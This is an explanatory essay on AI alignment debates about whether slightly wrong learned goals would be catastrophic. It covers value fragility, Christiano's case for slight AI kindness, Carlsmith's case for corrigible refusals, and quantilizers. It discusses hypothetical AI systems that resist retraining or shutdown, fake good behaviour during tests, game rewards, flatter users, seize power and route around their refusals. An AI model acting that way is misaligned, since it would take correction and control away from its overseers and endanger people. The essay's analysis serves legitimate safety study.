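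The usual explanation is inductive bias. Many different settings of a network's parameters compute nearly the same simple function, and training is much more likely to end at one of these than at a setting that computes something needlessly complicated. Training is therefore more likely to produce some of the goals that fit the data than others.

This weakens the claim that good goals are vanishingly unlikely, but it doesn't show that training will find them. The goal that fits the data and is simplest for the network could still be a bad one, and it could look bizarre to us. Ilyas and colleagues found evidence of something like this in image classifiers in 2019. They traced many adversarial examples to patterns that help predict an image's label but make no intuitive sense to people. The people who chose the data hadn't known these patterns were there.

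Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that the preferences of a powerful AI system might be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. Experiments on ordinary networks suggest more regularity. In 2018, Draxler and colleagues showed that a continuous path of parameter settings that all perform well can connect the end points of separate training runs. In 2022, Moschella and colleagues found that models trained on different data can develop internal representations so similar that one model can use another's without further training. Neither result was about goals, and two systems that represent the world in the same way could still have different goals. But the results make it more plausible that developers could use ordinary scientific methods to study how training shapes goals.

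The argument from unpredictability also seems to prove too much. Developers already turn raw language models into useful assistants by rewarding the answers that people, or other models, approve of. If the result of training were unpredictable, it would be hard to explain why this works. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith also doubts that AI motives will be alien, because models learn so much from human writing at the start of training.

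### When an odd motive scores better

A researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks made a more precise argument for strange goals in comments about the book on the forum LessWrong. The simulated mouse could keep its wrong goal because that goal and the intended one nearly always scored equally well in training. The researcher thinks such ties are rare outside toy examples, and that one motive usually scores slightly better than the rest, often not the one the developers intended. Training data contain many small, systematic effects that nobody knows about, so developers guess wrongly about which motive will score best.

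Suppose a system with humanlike empathy is solving mathematical problems and spends an extra 0.03% of its reasoning worrying whether its human overseers think well of it. It would lose to a system with some stranger motive that let it work through ten million calculus problems in a row with complete concentration. The researcher also gives a real example, in which human feedback rewarded agreeable answers over sincere ones more than most engineers had expected, which led to a wave of sycophantic models that flatter their users. The problem should get worse as developers train systems on longer tasks with more freedom, because it becomes harder to guess which behaviour will score best.

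This is a better argument than the lottery. On this view, training would produce a goal that nobody intended even if it favours simple solutions and its results are quite regular. Searching harder for the best score wouldn't help, because the unintended goal has the best score.

This argument requires training to be very exact, though. In the earlier example of the mouse, training could stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best possible return, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the humanlike motive wastes 0.03% of a system's effort and lowers its return by about 0.0003, that loss is well within the tolerance, and training could easily leave the motive in place. Many small losses of this kind might add up to a large one, but the researcher's example doesn't show that they would.

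The winning motive also doesn't have to be alien. A system could keep its empathy but stop worrying about its overseers while doing calculus. That would remove the wasted effort and leave its goals only slightly wrong. Sycophancy in real systems looks more like this than like Mink, because flattery is a familiar human failing. It is also partly a fault in the reward, since the people rating the answers preferred the agreeable ones. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about the whole book, arguing that every behaviour the book lists as evidence of alien drives fits human drives better.

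*IABIED Book Review* notes that the book apparently omits one of the clearest experiments in its favour, in which a CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level after the researchers had moved the coin. But running to the end of the level is an easy goal to understand, and someone who knew where the coin had been in training could have guessed it. Experiments and real models therefore give much stronger support to the claim that training often produces unintended motives than to the claim that those motives will be incomprehensible.

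### Whether the strangeness would show in time

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst divergence to appear only once a system is very capable. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but usually can't repair in flight. Developers can correct an AI system while it is weak, but their methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone. Such a system would also have a reason to resist retraining, because a version of it with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones. Many people would similarly refuse a treatment that made them care only about having as many descendants as possible.

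In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her critical review of the book, Clara Collier says that this scenario requires a radical discontinuity between the first system with general human-level intelligence and the ones before it. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* likewise asks why there would be no period in which an AI system might defeat humanity but could also lose. A system desperate to protect its goals from retraining might even act during that period, while its chances were still poor.

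If abilities grow gradually, people have more opportunities to notice that a system's goals are strange. A chatbot like Mink might start to neglect its users in favour of odd word fragments while it was still weak, and its developers could then investigate and change its training. But they would get this warning only if the strange option were available to a weak system. Humans liked sweetness long before anyone could make a calorie-free sweetener, and until then, someone watching them eat fruit and honey would have had little reason to expect diet soda.

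## The view that learned goals land close enough

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the long-term effects of AI, accepts that nobody is likely to get human values exactly into a machine, but she doubts that this is enough to ruin the future. In the classic illustrations of value fragility, someone writes down what is good but leaves out an item such as boredom or consciousness. Grace suspects that if a hundred people spent a hundred years on the description, they might get quite close. She also expects a system that learned about human flourishing from many examples to get closer than someone writing a description by hand.

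Grace explains this with faces. Someone describing a human face in words might forget to mention nostrils, and a picture based on the description would look horrible. A network that learned from photographs would get many details slightly wrong, but most of its faces would look like faces. She first made this comparison in an essay about fragility and returned to it in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), when image generators were already producing convincing portraits of people who didn't exist. She wrote that trained systems don't usually leave out a nose, even though one could call faces fragile because a face without one looks wrong.

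If values combine by multiplication, neglecting one part entirely can be much worse than getting every part slightly wrong. In the earlier example of twenty parts, neglecting one reduced the product to 0. If a future can instead score anything from 0 to 1 on each part, one that scores 0.99 on all twenty has a product of about 0.82. This is reassuring only if there aren't too many parts, because with a thousand of them the same 1% shortfall on each gives a product of about 0.00004. The argument also assumes that a slight error in a learned concept leads to a slight shortfall in the result, which Grace's critics dispute.

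### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

Nate Soares replied to Grace that he would be impressed when the most facelike image a system could find still looked human. The image generators in her example are generative adversarial networks, which train a generator to produce images and a discriminator to tell them apart from real photographs. People who want a portrait normally use only the generator. Soares had in mind a search for the image that scores highest with a network that judges faces, and this image need not look like a face. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay about adversarial examples, warns that a network we think we have trained to recognize birds may have learned to recognize some strange set of images instead.

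Grace's defenders answered that nobody makes portraits this way. One argued that the natural way to get a generator's most facelike image is to use the most probable setting of its random inputs. He did this with a well-known generator and got an ordinary human face.

Both sides are right, but about different procedures. Suppose a network scores a very large collection of images, and one in a million isn't a face but scores higher than every real face. Someone who draws a thousand images at random has about a 0.1% chance of seeing one of these. A program that examines a billion images and keeps the highest-scoring one will come across about a thousand of them and almost certainly keep one. The network is equally accurate in both cases.

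An AI system that imitates good behaviour works more like the generator. One that compares many plans using a learned estimate of how good each would be works more like the search. Some reinforcement learning systems already similarly pair an "actor" that chooses actions with a "critic" that estimates how good they are. One participant in the discussion predicted that if developers stopped training a discriminator but kept training the generator against it, the generator would start producing strange, inhuman images. He thought an actor would exploit a critic in the same way once people stopped correcting the critic. Experiments on overoptimized reward models have tested something close to this.

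Generated faces are therefore good evidence that a network can learn a human concept well enough to produce typical examples of it, but much weaker evidence that the learned concept would stay accurate in a search for the most extreme example. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that Grace's objections either have answers in existing work or no longer apply if the argument for danger is changed slightly. This seems right for the objection about faces, since someone worried about AI can start the argument from a system that searches.

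### Correcting errors before they become permanent

Grace gives more weight to whether an AI system takes over the world suddenly. If one does, she agrees that imperfect alignment is a big problem, though not obviously one that destroys all value. If AI systems instead gradually become a large part of the world, people can keep modifying them, changing their roles and building new systems. The outcome then depends on how quickly people correct the systems compared with how quickly the systems gain influence.

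Suppose the harm each year is proportional to the AI systems' influence multiplied by the size of the error in their goals. If their influence doubles every year and people halve the error every year, the harm stays the same. If people take two years to halve the error, the harm grows by about 41% a year. Slightly wrong goals could therefore remain a minor problem or become a disaster, depending on how fast the systems gain influence and how fast people correct the error.

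Grace points out that the world already contains many agents and processes that don't share broad human values, including corporations, political competition and some strange individuals. There are also laws, social pressure and people who campaign against abuses. She finds the present situation fairly alarming, but it isn't obvious to her that imperfect AI systems would make it worse, and she thinks they might even help. If the AI systems' values eventually became permanent, she thinks people might still recognize the result as a wonderful utopia, though not the best one they could have imagined.

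Others in the discussion thought the system itself might help with the corrections. If it understood and respected people's wish to stay in control, it would presumably ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could then correct other errors in its values later, even if it had become powerful very quickly. This argument depends on the system learning to respect human control, because an error in that part of its goal could prevent people from correcting all the others.

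Grace calls these empirical questions about the sizes of different effects and says she hasn't seen much analysis of them. Her argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a slight error is always fatal, but it is much less reassuring to someone who expects AI systems to gain influence faster than people can find out what is wrong with them.

### Human concepts before any goal

Language models give another reason to expect small errors, because they learn a great deal about people before developers try to give them a goal. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a network learns to predict text written by people. It predicts conversations and stories better if it can represent what counts as helping someone, what hurts people and when a character is lying. When developers later reward helpful and honest answers, the network already has the concepts it needs. Training tends to favour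 goals that are easy to learn, so this network should be more likely to learn goals based on human concepts than one that started from nothing.

In an early informal test, someone asked a version of GPT-3, one of OpenAI's older language models, a series of moral questions. One was whether it is okay to kick kittens if doing so warms your heart, and the model concluded that it isn't, because kittens can feel pain. It did worse when the user described gently taking $50 from an old woman's purse and feeling proud of it. It concluded that this was good if she could afford to lose the money. These answers are sometimes wrong, but in familiar ways. (This version had already had some training to follow instructions, so the answers don't come from pretraining alone.)

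The obvious objection is that a system can know what people value without valuing it. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer could predict our moral judgements perfectly and ignore them. Pretraining gives a model human concepts that its goals could be built from, but something else has to determine which ones they are built from. Those concepts also include flattery, revenge and the enjoyment of power, which people have written a great deal about. Depending on the prompt, a model that has only been pretrained can imitate the kind people or the cruel people in its data.

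It is still unclear how later training selects from all this. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers understand little about how the successive stages, from pretraining onwards, shape a model's final values. Some regularities are starting to appear, though. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines 66 values from developers' lists of the values and traits they want their models to have. It tests how well one can predict what training a model to follow one value will do to its behaviour on others it wasn't trained on.

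Measurements of the network's internal activity while it applied the values in context gave significantly better predictions than methods based on written descriptions of the values. Two values can look similar on paper without being closely connected in the way training affects a model, so developers who judge how close a learned goal is to the intended one by reading descriptions may misjudge how the model will behave. The study also found initial evidence that different models organize values similarly, which should make errors easier to predict. This is encouraging for people who hope to correct errors, but it doesn't show how large the errors are.

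### Whether specifying values turned out to be easy

Developers could get around the gap between knowing and valuing by using a language model's judgements as the goal for a second system. The second system would try to bring about whatever the model judged to be good, so the model's knowledge of human values would define its goal. Developers would still need to make the second system pursue this goal, but they would no longer have to write the goal by hand.

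Matthew Barnett made a related argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He distinguishes the problem of specifying an explicit function that judges outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would from the problem of getting an AI system to care about maximizing that function. He argues that Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI used to present both problems as hard, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had come close to solving the first.

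One of Barnett's examples is Yudkowsky's old story about a person who wishes for their mother to be far away from a burning building. A genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. The story was meant to show how many unstated judgements a wish depends on, such as wanting the mother to arrive alive and unburned. Barnett says that GPT-4 usually follows the intention behind an instruction and can say which outcomes are bad. People can also see its judgements, whereas a system that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing. He adds that he isn't claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI ever thought an advanced AI system would fail to understand them.

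MIRI's side replied that its argument had always been about getting a system to care. Soares has said that most of the alignment problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than deciding what to point it at. Barnett responds by citing MIRI's own statements, including a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". This part of the dispute is mostly about what MIRI argued in the past, and Barnett thinks its current arguments matter far more.

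Other critics argued that the harder a system optimizes a function, the more accurate the function needs to be. Answers that are good enough for a chatbot might not be good enough for a robot, because a robot acting in the physical world has many more ways to exploit the differences between the function and what people want. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and points out that Yudkowsky's story only required the judgements already in a person's head.

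But people normally make moral judgements about options that someone has thought of. A powerful optimizer would search through an enormous number of other options and choose the one the function rated highest, which brings back the problem with the face-judging network. Barnett's argument is persuasive about how well models judge ordinary outcomes, but whether anyone could safely maximize those judgements is a separate question. Someone in a similar discussion suggested that the approach might still work for less powerful systems, which could then help with alignment research.

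### A system that cares very slightly

A learned goal could be mostly wrong and still include some concern for people. Paul Christiano has argued that even a tiny amount of concern might be enough for an AI system to leave them alive and well. He was objecting to how confidently Soares and Yudkowsky predict that a system that took over would use everyone's atoms for something else. He still puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thinks we should try hard to avoid one.

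By kindness, he means using some share of one's resources to help weak agents that already exist get what they want. With roughly a hundred billion stars in each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, a trillionth of those resources would be about two billion stars. If a system controlled only the Sun, it could leave Earth all its sunlight by spending a billionth of the Sun's output on people, but not by spending a trillionth, because Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light. Christiano thinks that at a trillionth, it matters whether someone survives if the system stores their brain state and runs it later, but at a billionth he doesn't think people would have to die at all.

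Christiano's argument starts from humans, the only intelligent minds we have been able to observe. He thinks humans would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on protecting what weaker agents want. They also have many different preferences, and a mind with more preferences is more likely to include a kind one. If each of 3,000 preferences independently had a one in a thousand chance of being kind, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one was. Preferences from the same training process may not be independent, so the real chance could be much lower. But Christiano thinks selection pressure against such a small amount of kindness would be trivial, and he doesn't see how anyone can be confident that AI systems will have a million times less of it than humans.

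In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky answers that human kindness depended on a long list of accidents. People needed to trade favours, they weren't clever enough to keep exact track of who owed what, and they used empathy to predict one another. Yudkowsky thinks aliens would be unlikely to share these accidents and that AI systems almost certainly wouldn't. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the list. If ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, kindness has many possible causes, and other minds would probably have some of their own. AI systems learn to imitate people who are known to be kind, and developers reward them for at least appearing kind.

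Christiano finds one argument on the other side more compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, and might have removed their kindness if it had kept optimizing them as they became clever. Developers, by contrast, keep optimizing AI systems as the systems become more capable. Christiano replies that this would remove kindness only if being kind made a system do worse in training, but he agrees that enough training under that condition would eventually remove it.

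Soares accepts that people might well have an enjoyable future if a system spent a trillionth of its resources on them in precisely the right way. But he argues that there are many ways to care about what weak agents want, and that most of them wouldn't do people much good. For example, a system might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive the results. It is also unclear what satisfying a baby's preferences would involve, or whether the baby should be allowed to grow up. Soares doubts that humans have this kind of kindness either. He thinks that if they met a young alien species, they would want to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of simply giving it what it wanted.

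Soares applies value fragility to caring itself, and thinks that slightly wrong caring could be worth nothing. Christiano answered that ordinary people don't help others in this way. In his view, if they tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, they would try something else. Some utilitarians might go ahead anyway, but most people respect others' autonomy and would ask before doing anything drastic.

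Soares was worried about a subtler failure, in which the creatures agree to every step but end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He compared them to teenagers who have foolish philosophies and receive enough power to commit to those philosophies permanently. Christiano replied that this was the wrong standard. He was claiming only that the system's help wouldn't be as bad for people as death, not that the system would work out what they would want after ideal reflection. He asked Soares to imagine a weaker species that could talk to humans and was waiting for them to arrive, wondering whether they would kill everyone. Humans who were even slightly kind, and had no reason to kill, wouldn't need a perfect theory of the species' good to leave it alone.

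Christiano has the stronger argument on this point, because an AI that helps people only with their consent can correct some of its mistakes, while one that cares about a fixed picture of human happiness would lack that safeguard. But training would still have to produce the first kind of AI, and he gives no strong reason to expect that specifically.

Soares said the conversation had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an unfriendly AI system would keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument supported at least a one in a thousand chance that a random set of drives would include preferences about existing agents. He remained much more sceptical that these preferences would lead a system to treat people well by their own standards.

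Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that kindness would survive reflection. A system might begin with a recognizably human idea of kindness and later decide that it is kindest to favour minds that could exist over those that already do. Habryka suspected that he might reach a similar conclusion. Christiano didn't believe that humans would lose 99% of their kindness to existing agents by thinking for longer. Another participant argued that a system with any kindness would avoid horrifying changes to itself if it could foresee them. Habryka answered that the process might never seem horrifying to the system, because its standards would be changing too.

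The surrounding discussion raised two further problems. First, a small preference for people's welfare might not help them if a stronger preference conflicted with it. Humans, for example, spend some money on protecting animals and far more on eating them. Christiano explicitly leaves such conflicting preferences aside and considers only a system nearly indifferent to people. Second, if many AI systems compete for resources and build their own successors, those that devote nothing to people would have a slight advantage. Over many generations they might replace the rest, unless the systems agreed to stop competing.

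## The view that a flawed goal is safe if it is not pursued without limit

Christiano and Soares were arguing about how a system would treat people once it controlled the future. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for systems that never take control in the first place. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay from November 2025, he grants much of the pessimists' case. He accepts that if a system has a long-term goal that isn't exactly right and optimizes for it extremely hard, the result will be roughly worthless to people. He also accepts that current training methods probably can't get such a goal exactly right. But he argues that developers don't need to build systems whose goals have to withstand that much optimization. (He was about to start a job at the AI company Anthropic, and wrote that he was speaking only for himself.)

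### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Carlsmith takes the terms "sovereign" and "corrigible" from Yudkowsky. A sovereign AI has exactly the goals people would have on reflection, so they could safely let it run the whole future even if it ignored their attempts to stop it. A corrigible AI has other goals but still doesn't kill people or take over, even though taking over would help with almost any long-term goal.

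Carlsmith notes that a system can lack corrigibility, in the narrower sense of accepting correction and shutdown, without trying to seize power. Humans, for example, resist being killed or brainwashed, but they aren't currently trying to wipe each other out. He aims for a system that follows instructions without going rogue, which rules out both resisting shutdown and seizing power.

Even a sovereign AI with perfect values would probably take over, because it could do more good than a quarrelsome and imperfect humanity. Carlsmith wants to avoid this too, so he asks whether the system would turn down a chance to seize power, rather than whether people would like its ideal world. The answer depends not only on the system's long-term goal but also on how satisfied it would be if it behaved, how much it objects to the steps a takeover would require, and how badly it wants to avoid a failed attempt.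 Developers can also limit its opportunities to seize power.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better aim for now, but they expect attempts to build it to fail. The disagreement is therefore about whether a system with somewhat strange motives could still be corrigible.

### Refusing an action and choosing a future

Carlsmith is hopeful mainly because refusals can depend on the action itself rather than on its long-run results. A person who is honest in this sense refuses to tell a lie now even if refusing will lead them to tell five later, whereas someone who wanted to minimize the number of lies would tell the first one.

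He thinks AI systems should follow instructions in the same way. The system would check whether an action follows its instructions and reject it if it doesn't. It wouldn't be trying to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime, so it would have no reason to resist a shutdown that kept it from following more.

Yudkowsky has long argued that a powerful agent would act as if it were maximizing one consistent utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history of the world. Otherwise, someone could lead the agent through a series of trades that left it where it started, but poorer. A rule that forbids only lying in the present is hard to fit into this picture. Carlsmith replies that the theorems behind the argument don't involve time. An agent can rank its options consistently today, when it cares about today's lies, and still care about tomorrow's lies instead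 when tomorrow comes. He also thinks the losses from inconsistency may be small. People who want to succeed usually gain more from going to the gym or learning to speak in public than from making sure no one can exploit their preferences with trick trades.

To explain why refusals can tolerate errors, Carlsmith compares them to image classification. A network that picks out pictures of cats has a somewhat inhuman concept of a cat, as adversarial examples show, but it can still label most new photographs correctly, including many unlike those in its training data. He thinks picking out the options that fit a common-sense reading of some instructions could be a similar task. The system has to correctly judge enough of the cases it meets, and its mistakes must not be catastrophic. Producing the most catlike image possible probably requires a much more accurate concept, for the same reason that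 searching for the highest-scoring face does.

Carlsmith imagines one system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. If caring about honesty makes the first system safe, caring about schmonesty might well make the second one safe too. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether some far-fetched case counts as lying and still both be trustworthy in an unusual situation.

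Carlsmith thinks honesty usually works as a filter, because an honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds. Even if the second system instead looked for the most schmonest action, he sees no reason why that action would involve seizing power. Optimizing for a long-term goal is more dangerous because power helps with almost any such goal.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* concludes that the case for value fragility needs a similar argument about corrigibility. Someone would have to show that slightly different standards for refusing that led to identical behaviour in training would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power later. Carlsmith hasn't seen such an argument. The demand is fair, but the lack of a good argument that refusals are fragile doesn't show that they are robust.

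### How hard a real system would push

It is unclear whether a very capable system would have to optimize its goals to the extreme. People often assume it would, because having a goal seems to mean pursuing it as far as possible. Carlsmith pointed out that the usual example, a paperclip maximizer, also assumes that the system values every additional unit of resources equally and cares about the whole future.

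Whether a system has reason to seize power depends heavily on how much it values additional resources. Suppose it can either cooperate with people and be sure of one galaxy, or try to seize all 20 billion within reach and get nothing if it fails. If it values every galaxy equally, the attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is better than 1 in 20 billion. If the first galaxy gives it 99% of everything it could want, the attempt is worthwhile only if that chance is above 99%.

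This helps answer Yudkowsky and Soares's point that at least one of a system's many preferences would probably be open-ended. The second system could have such a preference, with the last 1% of its satisfaction growing with every extra galaxy, and it would still decline most gambles. Carlsmith says their argument assumes that taking over has almost no downside for the system, in which case the last 1% would be enough to motivate a takeover.

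The time limit matters because power takes time to gain and use. A system that cares only about the next hour has little reason to follow a plan that takes a year to work. Carlsmith thinks these systems could still do valuable work, such as watching other AI systems for suspicious behaviour. Companies will also want systems that pursue results over several years, but he sees no strong commercial reason to give them goals that cover all future galaxies.

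A system could also plan for the long term only because someone instructed it to, with different copies following different instructions. It would work hard towards the result without valuing it for its own sake. But a system told to make money over ten years still has a reason to stop people from changing its instructions in the second year. Carlsmith therefore accepts that some useful systems will need refusals strong enough to outweigh this incentive.

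It is an open question how far a system could push a slightly odd idea of helpfulness before its behaviour diverged. As a toy model, suppose the system increases some quantity x, such as how closely it manages a user's affairs. It values the result at x, but the true value is $x - cx^2$, where c is the size of the system's error. If c is 0.01, the true value is 9 at x = 10, reaches a maximum of 25 at x = 50, and falls to 0 at x = 100. If c is 0.0001, the true value doesn't fall to 0 until x reaches 10,000.

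In this model, a smaller error allows more optimization, but never an unlimited amount. The model also shows why limiting optimization can be better for people even though the system scores lower on its own measure. But real errors may not grow so smoothly. The scheduler that learned to book restaurants seemed to work perfectly until the pandemic, when its error suddenly mattered a great deal.

Many people expect competition among AI systems to limit the harm from flawed goals, but Carlsmith has looked for a strong reason to believe this and hasn't found one. One possible reason is that rivals would stop each system from going from 90% to 99.9999% of what it could achieve, and the worst divergence would happen in that last stretch. But the most a system can achieve already depends on what its rivals let it do, and it could still pursue its goal as hard as possible within those limits. The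 systems might also reach a bargain and act like a single agent.

Having many AI systems might help more before a takeover than after one. If a thousand systems had to work together to seize power and then shared the gains equally, each would expect only a thousandth of the gains. People could make cooperating with humans more attractive by credibly promising the systems some of what they want, which would take few resources if their wants were modest.

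### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, described a precise way to limit how hard a system optimizes. Her proposed system, called a quantilizer, starts from a baseline that assigns a probability to each possible action, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by its estimate of how good they are, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

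If D(a) is the probability of action a in the baseline, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

$$Q_q(a)=\begin{cases}D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the baseline. As q approaches 0, it comes to choose the highest-ranked action that the baseline ever takes.

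No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the baseline. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's, even if the system's estimate of what is good leaves out the harm. For q = 0.01, the limit is 100 times the baseline's expected harm.

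For example, suppose one in 10,000 baseline actions is a disaster, and the system's flawed estimate ranks all the disasters at the top. A maximizer, which always takes the highest-ranked action, will cause one. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks from the top 100 of every 10,000 actions, so its chance of causing a disaster is 1%. At q = 0.001 the chance is 10%, and at q = 0.0001 it is 100%, the same as the maximizer's.

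Best-of-N sampling draws N actions from the baseline and keeps the one with the highest score. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes it as simpler than quantilizing and almost as good. The method makes no action more than N times as likely as it was under the baseline, so its expected harm is at most N times the baseline's. The benefits of optimizing harder may grow much more slowly than this bound.

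*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) includes a proof that if the quality of the actions is normally distributed, the average gain from choosing among N of them is at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations, even if the chooser can see each action's true quality. Going from 100 actions to 10,000 raises the limit on the gain from about 3.0 to about 4.3 standard deviations, while the limit on harm rises from 100 to 10,000 times the baseline's harm.

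Taylor also proved that if we limit how much more likely any action can become than it is in the baseline, a quantilizer achieves the highest expected score within that limit, as *When to use quantilization* explains. A method that adds a bonus for acting like a human doesn't necessarily enforce such a limit, because a high enough score can outweigh the bonus.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies a similar idea to systems whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. The system explores, records which situations seem to give high reward, and picks one of them at random. If the signal is wrong in only a small fraction of situations, the system loses little on average over time. Some common ways of adding randomness to a system's choices don't give comparable guarantees.

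MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduced Taylor's work, illustrates the danger of unlimited optimization with a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would be unlikely to choose a strategy that people would hardly ever use. For the same reason, it would be unlikely to hand the job to a maximizer, whereas a system that accepted any good enough result might do so.

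This protection depends on the baseline. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) examines quantilizers that start from a uniform baseline, where every option is equally likely, along with other decision rules. This baseline contains no information about which actions people would consider normal or safe. A human baseline is safer but limits what the system can do. If only one human plan in a billion would solve a problem, q has to be about a billionth for the quantilizer to be likely to choose it, which raises the limit on harm to about a billion times the baseline's harm.

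Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee too. If a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, quantilizing each choice separately with q = 0.01 can make it a million ($100^3$) times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions. It builds on an earlier version for repeated games that assumes the costs are independent.

The quantilizer's guarantee also requires that nothing the system's score leaves out can make an action enormously better than it looks. Otherwise, a few wonderful actions could balance some terrible ones in the baseline's average, and the quantilizer might pick only the terrible ones. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if the missing part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the baseline has any guarantee. If there is a limit only on how bad the missing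 part can be, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimization.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing as the baseline. The systems that maximized their scores all found bad solutions. In one task, a hopper that was supposed to move forward received reward for leaning forward, so it leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the system trapped the ball between two bumpers to keep scoring.

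Quantilizers did better than these systems on all three tasks, but they beat imitation only with the hopper, where a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the pinball game and a driving task, even though pinball was the one task where they had a theoretical guarantee. Carey points out that the trained networks only approximated the ideal quantilizer, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply to them.

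### Finding a way around the refusals

A quantilizer limits how hard a system searches for a good action, while Carlsmith's corrigible system could search as hard as ever and rely on its refusals for safety. One objection to this is the nearest unblocked neighbor problem. If developers stop a system from reaching its goal in one harmful way, it may find the closest permitted way to do much the same thing, and developers can miss some of these ways even after forbidding others. For example, a system that wants to make money but refuses to lie might mislead people with true statements, or build a second system that lies for it.

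Carlsmith considers this one of the two biggest obstacles to corrigibility. The comparison with cat pictures is weakest here, because people don't normally choose photographs to fool the classifier. If breaking the rules is profitable, a system searching for profitable plans might be especially likely to find the harmful ones that its refusals fail to block.

This problem can arise even when a system's motives aren't strange. If the system had enough ways to take over, it could find one that satisfied an entirely human idea of honesty. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to close off as many routes as they can from outside, so that safety depends less on the system's refusals. He also thinks many of the worst actions are easy to name in advance, and that other AI systems could help find gaps in the instructions.

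The damage also depends on where the system's ambition comes from. If a slightly wrong idea of honesty is all that holds back a separate desire for profit, the error could be disastrous. If the system pursues profit only because it wants to follow instructions, a fault in that motive might also make it pursue profit less effectively, in which case it would become less useful instead of more dangerous.

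The other big obstacle is deciding how much weight to give the refusals. If a system is only slightly averse to lying, a large enough gain will outweigh the aversion. But if avoiding lies matters infinitely more than anything else, the tiny chance that something it says will turn out to be false may dominate its decisions. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a mistake, so developers have to find a weight strong enough to keep the system safe that still lets it do its job.

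### Refusals in new situations

Refusals also have to keep working when the system gets its first real opportunity to seize power, and developers can't safely test in advance whether they will. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike those in its training, simply because it was more intelligent and had more options.

Carlsmith thinks developers could make this jump smaller. They could increase a system's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly before giving it more freedom. They could also keep training it on the tasks it actually does. This plan works only if the system doesn't fake good behaviour during the tests, and developers in a race might not have time for it. Even with these precautions, he considers it extremely dangerous to trust that smarter-than-human systems with strange motives will refuse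 power. He hopes that less capable systems will help researchers find a better approach first.

One commenter on the essay doubted that trained refusals would be very deeply embedded in a system. Developers mostly reward systems for getting results, so the commenter expected the strongest planning to serve the task, with the refusals added on top. Such a system might treat an order to stop as another obstacle to the task.

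The commenter suggested giving the system the central goal of empowering the people in charge of it. A system that roughly had this goal might try to correct its own remaining errors. Carlsmith has called a similar idea, a long-term goal of keeping humans empowered, "a dicey game to play". With such a goal, the system would again be optimizing for something long-term that developers might have got slightly wrong.

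Another objection is that corrigibility might slowly disappear as more and more systems end up resisting correction. A corrigible system lets people change its values, including in ways that make it less corrigible, but a system that has stopped being corrigible won't let them change it back. Carlsmith replied that people could use corrigible systems to help make the next ones corrigible, and that the outcome depends on whether this effect is stronger than the drift away from corrigibility.

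### Competition

Competition makes developers less willing to accept any of these limits. A company whose system obeys the law will sometimes make less money than a rival whose system breaks it without penalty. With a quantilizer, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 could improve the company's results, but it would also raise the upper bound on expected harm tenfold. Much of that harm might fall on people outside the company.

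Carlsmith argues that there is also commercial demand for safety, because customers want systems that follow instructions. This demand should help with failures that customers notice and dislike, but it gives companies a weaker reason to prevent a rare disaster that mostly affects other people.

Even if most developers were careful, one might still build a system that optimizes without limit. A commenter saw this as a reason to try to build a safe one first and use it to stop everyone else. Some people go further and think the world will remain vulnerable without either a benevolent sovereign AI or enforced restrictions on AI development.

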